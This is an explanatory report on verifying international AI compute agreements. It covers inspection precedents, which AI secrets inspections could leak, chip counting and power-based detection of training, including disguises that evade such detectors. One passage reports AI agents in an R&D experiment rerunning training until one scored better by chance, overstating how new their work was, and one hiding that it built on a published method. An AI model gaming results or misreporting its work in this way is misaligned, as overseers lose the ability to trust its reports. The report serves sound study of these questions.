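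Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the scheme in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found a gap. A match shows that the items are identical but not that they are warheads. If the host declared a hundred identical empty containers, they would all match. The scheme therefore depends on the reference, which somebody has to guard between inspections and bring to each one.

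They also worried that an honest mistake could reveal the design. A slightly misaligned container would leave edges of high and low counts that trace part of it. If the beam failed altogether, the detectors would show the preload, and anyone who knew N_max could subtract the preload from it to recover the whole secret measurement. Philippe and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the risk of exposing secrets may deter a host from cheating. But an honest host with a badly aligned container runs the same risk. Cryptographers can resolve an ambiguous result by rerunning the test, thousands of times if necessary, but a neutron measurement can take hours.

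### Two numbers from a neutron beam

In a 2026 experiment, Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory returned to the information barrier but made it simple enough to inspect. Their method relies on each isotope absorbing neutrons strongly at particular energies. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so a full record of arrival times would show what an object is made of. Their circuit discards nearly all of that record, counting neutrons only in two short time windows that both sides have agreed on, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not.

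The inspector reads two totals from a row of lights and divides the first by the second. In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482. That difference is six times the measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An inspector could still learn something from this ratio about how much uranium-235 the object contains. The host therefore puts a uranium sheet of undisclosed thickness in the beam for every measurement. The inspector can work out at most the combined contents of the object and the sheet, which gives an upper limit for the object. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) had already used this method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They calculated that, for a plutonium weapon, a filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium would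 make the upper limit too loose to be useful.

The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector. To settle who builds it, the inspectors could supply n copies and let the host dismantle all but two. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that both would be left intact is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies.

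The test objects were thin metal plates, which are very different from a warhead. The team has not yet tried the circuit on plutonium, or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unsteady, and the six-fold figure comes from the two days when it was steady. Researchers on both sides of the present rivalry are interested in the approach, and a group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built on the same line of work with its own zero-knowledge scheme. But according to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement, so all the work since FT-34 has been practice.

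### Inside working factories

Inspectors have had more success with industrial secrets, and have used their methods under treaties. The closest parallel to AI is uranium enrichment. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, and the same machines can make reactor fuel, with around 4% uranium-235, or bomb material, with around 90%. The design of a centrifuge is a commercial secret, and it could also help someone build a bomb faster.

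IAEA inspectors can check a good deal without seeing the centrifuges, by weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave. But they can't rule out this way that the operator has rearranged the pipes between some of the centrifuges to make bomb material from undeclared uranium. In the early 1980s the countries that owned centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. A few times a year, inspectors may ask without warning to enter the centrifuge hall, and the operator has two hours to let them in. That is long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to undo illicit changes to the pipes. Inside, the inspectors keep to an agreed route and look mainly at the pipes.

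In the 1990s the IAEA added a cheaper and more powerful check. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium in single particles of dust. In FT-34 a particle like this revealed a weapons secret. In an enrichment plant it reveals how far the operator has enriched the uranium, which is what the inspectors are there to check, but almost nothing about how to build a centrifuge.

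The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further and included rules for protecting secrets. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host may then use managed access: it can remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. Inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections of chemical plants, but no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well managed access would work with a host that had something to hide.

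Inspectors under the convention can also use an information barrier. Their portable instrument separates a sample into its ingredients, breaks up the molecules and compares the fragments with a library of known chemicals. Run normally, it would show everything in the sample, including a company's unpublished recipe. In blinded mode, the software reports only the chemicals that matter to the treaty. The host still has to trust the software, but protecting secrets is easier here than with warheads because the chemical fingerprint of a nerve agent isn't secret. Inspectors can bring their own template, so they don't need to borrow a genuine article for comparison.

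Biological weapons have no such fingerprint. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as Daley notes, and the plant around it may be full of commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Finding a dangerous microbe would not prove a violation either, because vaccine makers and defence laboratories keep them legally. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents held in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector has to judge the purpose of the work by asking about research plans, production records and staff.

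Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Fear for commercial secrets was one reason the talks failed, but Daley also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls. American officials also argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. That objection made the others harder to answer, because few governments will expose their companies' secrets for a check they expect to fail.

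At the enrichment and chemical plants, inspectors could judge compliance from a simple physical signature, so they had little need to understand the process that produced it. A cap on AI chips also has such a signature, but a ban on training models for a particular purpose is closer to the case of the fermenter, which did not.

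## Which AI secrets matter most, and how easily are they copied?

The harm an inspection could do to an AI developer depends on which secrets the inspectors come across. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists models, data and code as the things a verification scheme must protect, above all from theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see even more, including how a company trains its models and divides up its compute, though they accept that much of this is rightly confidential. These secrets range in size from files that fill a disk to ideas that can be stated in a sentence. They also differ in what a thief could do with them and how soon they go out of date.

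### What there is to steal

The weights are the most complete secret to steal, because a thief who gets them has the finished model without paying for the training. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. Computers usually store each weight in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills one or two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but it is also enough data for a company to notice leaving its network. Running the model takes software that is mostly public and a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, although serving it to millions of people takes far more chips.

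Stolen weights lose their value fairly quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, stealing the best closed model today gives a thief about half a year's lead over someone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. Half a year is a long time if the model is good at breaking into computer networks. But weights reveal a model's architecture and little about its training recipe, so the thief would have to steal again to get the next model.

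Training code is much smaller, at about 20 megabytes for half a million lines, and the settings add very little. A rival with both could repeat a training run or base its own next run on a method that works, but it would still need the chips, the data and engineers who can follow the code. Companies also fit their methods to their own equipment, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that innovations tied to one firm's mix of models, hardware and supporting software may never spread to the rest of the industry. Code dates quickly because developers rewrite it for new models and chips. It also shows a thief which ideas the developer has adopted, and that knowledge stays useful for longer.

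An architecture can be described on a page, and anyone who knows it can build a copy, but the copy is useless until someone trains it. Nearly all of today's language models are variants of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the differences between the variants have mattered surprisingly little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more compute a small Transformer needed when popular refinements were removed one at a time. Most of the refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The exact layout of a rival's Transformer is therefore a secret of modest value. A successor to the Transformer would be worth much more, and might stay valuable for years.

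Ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) of raw training data take up about 40 terabytes. Much of this data comes from the public web, so the secret part is smaller. It includes how the developer selects and mixes the text, the worked examples it commissioned, and its training environments, which are automatically marked exercises where a model learns by trial and error to do tasks such as repairing a program. A thief with chips and a reasonably capable model could use this material immediately. It stays useful longer than the weights it helped to produce, because a developer can use it again on the next model, though an exercise stops being useful once the model always gets it right.

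An algorithmic insight is an idea that makes training or running models more efficient or more capable, and some can be stated in a sentence. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on making their models larger. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models. An inspector could memorize an insight this short and leave with it undetected, even if guards searched for disk drives. A rival would still need its own chips, data and engineers to use it. The insight keeps its value until someone publishes it, rediscovers it or finds something better, which can take weeks or a decade.

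### Expensive to find, cheap to pass on

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models to reach that one-sentence result about model size and data. Anyone who has read it can explain it to a colleague in a minute.

Company accounts show the same imbalance on a larger scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on compute for research and development with their spending on the final training runs that produced released models. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, are based on documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong.

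| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Spending has grown since. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for all types of compute in 2026 at about $50 billion.

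If a rival could learn exactly what worked and pay only for the final run, it would spend about a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. That saving is an upper limit, because the rival would still have to make or steal the artificial data, and because some of OpenAI's experiments were for later models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in how companies divide their compute. Companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of their compute should go to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

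Much of the knowledge gained from the experiments is about what fails. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small tests but disappoint in large ones. A laboratory's record of its failures could therefore save a rival a lot of money, even though nothing in it would make a model better. By one count, however, about half the innovations in two well-known models needed very little compute to develop.

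### How fast rivals have caught up

The best-known case of rapid copying began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they learn to do this largely by trial and error. OpenAI kept the method secret, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI's colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1, the most famous of these, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their very rough guess for o1 is ten times that. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement.

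Other laboratories didn't need to see OpenAI's code for this. They knew that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew the outline of its architecture, but not the details or the training methods, built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The gap was presumably due to the details the team had not seen.

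Researchers also carry ideas between laboratories when they change jobs, and it is unclear whether the followers gain more from this than the leaders. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move the other way, often for higher pay. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders can also read whatever the followers publish.

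A few cases have reached the courts. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2025 xAI accused a departing engineer, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, of copying confidential files about its Grok models. Both cases involve files, probably because copying a file leaves a record and remembering an idea does not. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often insights spread.

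### Learning from a rival's answers

Companies can also copy a good deal from a model without getting inside the laboratory. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. (Strictly, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, but most people now use the word more loosely.) AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

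Larger efforts don't need much data either. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (around 16 gigabytes of text). On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, and by far more in narrow ones, but admits the evidence is patchy.

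In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an "industrial scale". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that these six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that disguised who was asking, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

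China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory contains no evidence. The advisory does list many models, but the lists are hard to reconcile with its own dates. For example, it says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The mistake may be only in the dates, but it makes the rest of the advisory less credible.

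Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's analysis supports the second view. A company generally needs its own training environments and large-scale trial and error to build a strong reasoning model, and distillation doesn't provide them.

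Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities, but the student's owner doesn't learn the teacher's architecture, code or training recipe. The accusations are therefore good evidence that abilities spread, but weak evidence that insights do. The teacher's owner can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, unless an agreement obliges it to let inspectors query the model.

### What a copied idea leaves out

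Sociologists of science have long doubted that a written design is enough to build from. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers and concluded that the work relied heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pick up by practice and cannot fully write down. The designers' computer programs could only approximate an explosion, so the designers had to judge when to trust the results.

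Their historical evidence is that copying a bomb took about as long as inventing one. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but the Soviets still needed four years after the war to test a copy, which was no faster than the Americans had been without such a description. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, needed more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so. A shortage of uranium explains part of the Soviet delay, so missing skill can't explain all of it.

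AI engineers do have tacit knowledge. They learn from experience how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, or which small experiment to trust. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier development, a small group for such a large industry. But a rival can acquire this skill more quickly than skill in bomb design, because an AI engineer can run an experiment overnight, whereas a bomb designer could test an idea only with an enormous explosion. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, perhaps all of it. The skill would then be in those systems' weights, which a thief could copy.

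Some of the best ideas work properly only at large scale, which is a second obstacle to copying them. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain on small models but could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. They argue that most of the missing gain comes from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

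They express the benefit as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only C/f(C). For many improvements f is a constant. But suppose the error that training can still remove falls as a·C^(−α) with the old method and as b·C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = k·C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If β is larger than α, the advantage keeps growing with compute. As an invented example, let α/β be 0.8. Then f grows as C^0.2, and a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute gets 100^0.2, or about 2.5 times, less out of the same idea.

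Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at reaching a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate that switching to the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, that gain and the factor of 3.7 from balancing model size and data make up 88% of the progress they can account for. The largest models they trained had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

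*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation: developers may have found ideas that suit large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. If so, developers held under a cap might start finding ideas that suit the capped scale.

A start-up or criminal group that learned an idea that depends on scale could do little with it, but a rival state with large data centres could get nearly the full benefit. If a cap gave two states the same amount of compute, the idea's dependence on scale would not protect its owner from the other state at all.

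The third piece of evidence is an experiment in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a better method for the late stages of training a language model. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, but neither agent had seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from the human method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated how new their work was.

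Those two results show that a recent insight was hard for these models to discover independently, which makes it worth protecting, but they don't measure how easy it was to copy. Later runs come closer to testing that. The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the paper. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result.

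So knowing the idea helped, but the rest of the work was still difficult, which supports MacKenzie and Spinardi up to a point. But the copyists were AI agents working alone on a small budget, whereas a rival state would give human experts months to do the work, possibly with better AI to help them. Owen and Bye tested a single method and did not include a human team trying to copy it, so nobody knows how long a competent laboratory would have taken. Owners of secrets should also worry that Astra did not mention it had built on the published method, and that the researchers could tell only because they could see how it had worked. If a rival state used an insight that its inspectors had brought home, the owner would have little chance of proving it.

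### When the secret would have spread anyway

If rivals find or copy most insights within months, letting an inspector see one shortens its owner's lead by only those months. Abiri (2025) makes the related argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no lead in AI lasts long enough to justify the risk of racing ahead without safety rules. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

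Newer figures seem to show a similar pattern. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6% in June 2026, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, also a record low. But Abiri's source had already put the gap at 2%, so it and Bloomberg must be measuring different things, or 6% would not have been a record. A gap in percentage points also depends on the test, because two models of very different ability will score almost the same if the questions are too easy for both.

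A delay in months is easier to interpret. Mantell and Stewart report a delay of six or seven months for open-weight models on cybersecurity, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens export controls and tries to stop distillation. If seven months is typical, and an inspector learns today of a discovery that a laboratory made three months ago, a leak would gain a rival about four months, part of which it would spend on a new training run.

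Losing a four-month lead is tolerable if the agreement prevents something much worse. But four months is an average, and it may miss the secrets that matter most. Ideas become widely known when rivals reproduce them, so an idea that a company has kept to itself for three years doesn't appear in anyone's statistics. The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, insights go out of date sooner, but a four-month lead is worth as much as an eight-month lead was before.

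The biggest problem with the argument is that today's delays occur without a cap on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Epoch AI concludes that neither copying nor distillation is likely to make up for a tenfold difference. Followers lag partly because they have fewer chips, even when they know how to use them. An agreement that held both sides to the same amount of compute would remove that disadvantage. A rival that learned an insight could then catch up as soon as it finished a new training run, and the owner could not stay ahead by buying more chips.

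## How much of a compute cap can be checked by counting chips?

Counting AI chips requires no access to a developer's files, yet it gives an upper limit on how much computation the chips' owner can have done:

C_max = N × F × T

The most compute a set of chips can perform is C_max = N × F × T, where N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and T is the time in seconds. No training run on those chips can have used more than C_max, whatever code the owner ran.

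### What a count can prove

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips can do at most 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The state therefore cannot have broken the cap in that time, and an inspector can establish this without knowing anything about its models.

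With 100,000 chips, the most computation possible in ninety days is 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times the cap. The owner may have spent all ninety days answering customers' questions, or may have spent the first twelve training a model that exceeds the cap. The inspector can't tell which by counting chips, and so has to find out what the chips did.

Even for the smaller state, a chip count proves compliance for only 116 days, because 10,000 chips at full speed would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement would need to limit how long a single run may last. Real runs take longer to reach that total because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A cautious verifier would still use the peak speed, since the owner may be unusually efficient.

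Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. If the 10,000 chips could double their speed in the same way, they could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, and counting them would no longer prove compliance. Negotiators therefore have to decide which operations count towards the cap. A former US rule, which made developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counted both integer and floating-point operations.

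The leading AI powers have far too many chips for a count alone to show that they are obeying a compute cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the example, so that year's supply, running together at full speed, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a day. Counting chips is enough only if the cap is very high, the owner has few chips, or the agreement limits the number of chips itself.

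*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to count chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, each chip can exchange signals with servers at known locations, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. This would not require a visit, but an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

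### Working it out from the model

A verifier could instead estimate the compute from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model does about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the cap.

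This method works however many chips the owner has, but the owner must disclose the model's size and the amount of training data. Together, these show how the developer balances the two. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many recent models do, the owner would also have to disclose how many it uses.

The disclosure proves little by itself, because a developer that used 60 trillion tokens could declare 20 trillion and appear well under the cap. To catch this, the verifier would have to examine the data and code or independently measure what the chips did.

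### Owning chips and using them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that organisations declare the large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The ownership declaration describes data centres and their chips. The use declaration includes model weights, training code, training data and records of how people use the model.

Only the declaration of use contains a laboratory's core secrets. A rival could benefit directly from stolen weights and algorithms, but it could not build a better model from a list of data centres. The list might help an enemy choose military targets or judge how fast the owner could mobilise its computing. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

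To check the declarations, the verifier has to complete four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work really happened as declared, for example that a model came from the stated code and data.
2. Confirm that the declared work obeys the rules.
3. Confirm that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that the owner has no undeclared clusters big enough to break the rules.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation is possible, meaning one that uses the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months. An owner who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching false declarations but only a 30% chance of finding a secret cluster, a sensible cheat will build a secret cluster, so the whole system is only about 30% effective.

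For the state with 10,000 chips, the verifier only has to search for undeclared clusters, because the declared chips could not have broken the cap however they were used. The state does not have to disclose how it used them. For the owner of 100,000 chips, the verifier must also establish what the declared chips were doing. Comparing the declared compute with the cap of 10²⁶ is easy, but it is much harder to show that the declared figure is true and that nothing else ran.

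### Easier to find than to interpret

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces this kind of difficulty to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines what else inspectors might learn.

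Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these, including drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites, were at some point both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification.

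It is also hard to tell what a nuclear plant is being used for. A US official wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear sites from outside, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". States still accepted inspectors, because nuclear technology is niche.

A large chip cluster's demand for power and cooling helps outsiders find it but does not show what the chips are computing. AI is also highly integrated, unlike nuclear technology, so Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone.

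A verifier checking a compute cap doesn't have to tell military from civilian work, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP breaks a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP whoever carries it out. The verifier still has to tell a large training run from many smaller jobs, and inspectors might come across the secrets of a cluster's other users.

Technologies can also become easier to distinguish. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and American analysts struggled to tell the two programmes apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets still took off from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, more than any improvement in satellites, made missiles easy to monitor. Chips that could run models but not train them might likewise make data centres easier to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International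 Agreements About AI Development* lists such chips among the things that would have to be developed early.

### Measuring what the chips are doing

A verifier can learn something about what chips are doing without reading any code. Chips draw power, fill their memory and send data to one another in different patterns when training a model than when running a finished one. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which the synchronised peaks of training came within about 3% of the equipment's power limit, whereas running models left about 21% to spare.

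Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Built from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it was 98.2% accurate. They then spent five rounds disguising training as something else and improving the classifier in response. When training ran on a single chip, the classifier caught 43–87% of previously unseen training under the hardest disguises, which were designed by someone who had studied its previous version. When several chips trained together, as they must in any run near the cap, it caught at least 99.6%.

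Even a good classifier raises many false alarms in a large data centre. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute periods when no training was happening. If 100,000 chips were only serving customers, it would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. The verifier would have to look for large groups of chips that were flagged together for days.

The owner's software also reads these measurements, so the owner could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of a single chip. Using five seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of them at least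 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the traces it left, which raised the rate to at least 98%. A verifier might not have such a rule ready, because an inspected state would not reveal its disguise in advance.

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one that detects training by its regular rhythm of power use. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. These results are promising,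 but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

### From whether to how much

A cap limits the amount of training, so it isn't enough to know that some took place. Power might seem a good measure of the amount, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out:

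hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E] / r_hidden

The terms r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that an operation of the declared work might take. E is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. For example, if a declared operation might take from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy, a hidden one takes at least 0.5, and E is zero, the owner could hide 80% as much work as it declared. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have left.

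Measurements on A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. This worst case may not be achievable, but one way of running the chips hid at least 41%. If the verifier could repeat the declared work and the owner accepted other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

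If these percentages held for the owner of 100,000 chips, 41% of capacity would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three forbidden runs, and 5.9% would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the cap. A power meter alone therefore couldn't rule out a forbidden run, but combining it with repeated work might.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked a simpler question, whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared. A monitor of the chip's supply current learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a tiny model. An alarm meant only that the work was undeclared, and undeclared work unrelated to AI triggered alarms almost continuously.

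The recordings are the weak point, because if the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal and never raise the alarm. Kimpson compares the recordings to the reference warhead in a nuclear inspection, which is useful only if it is genuine. To be sure that the owner wasn't training a model during a recording, inspectors would probably need to know what software the chip was running, which is the secret the owner wanted to protect.

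### What the measurements reveal

Rahman and Tajdari say their readings preserve privacy because they contain no weights, training data or settings. But an analyst may be able to work backwards from physical measurements to the model. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that a chip's magnetic signal can reveal the structure of the network running on it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes such an attack that recovered the full architectures of 64 networks using a sensor at a chip's power cable. *Kraken* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to infer the weights themselves, and extends the method to language models and to readings taken from a distance.

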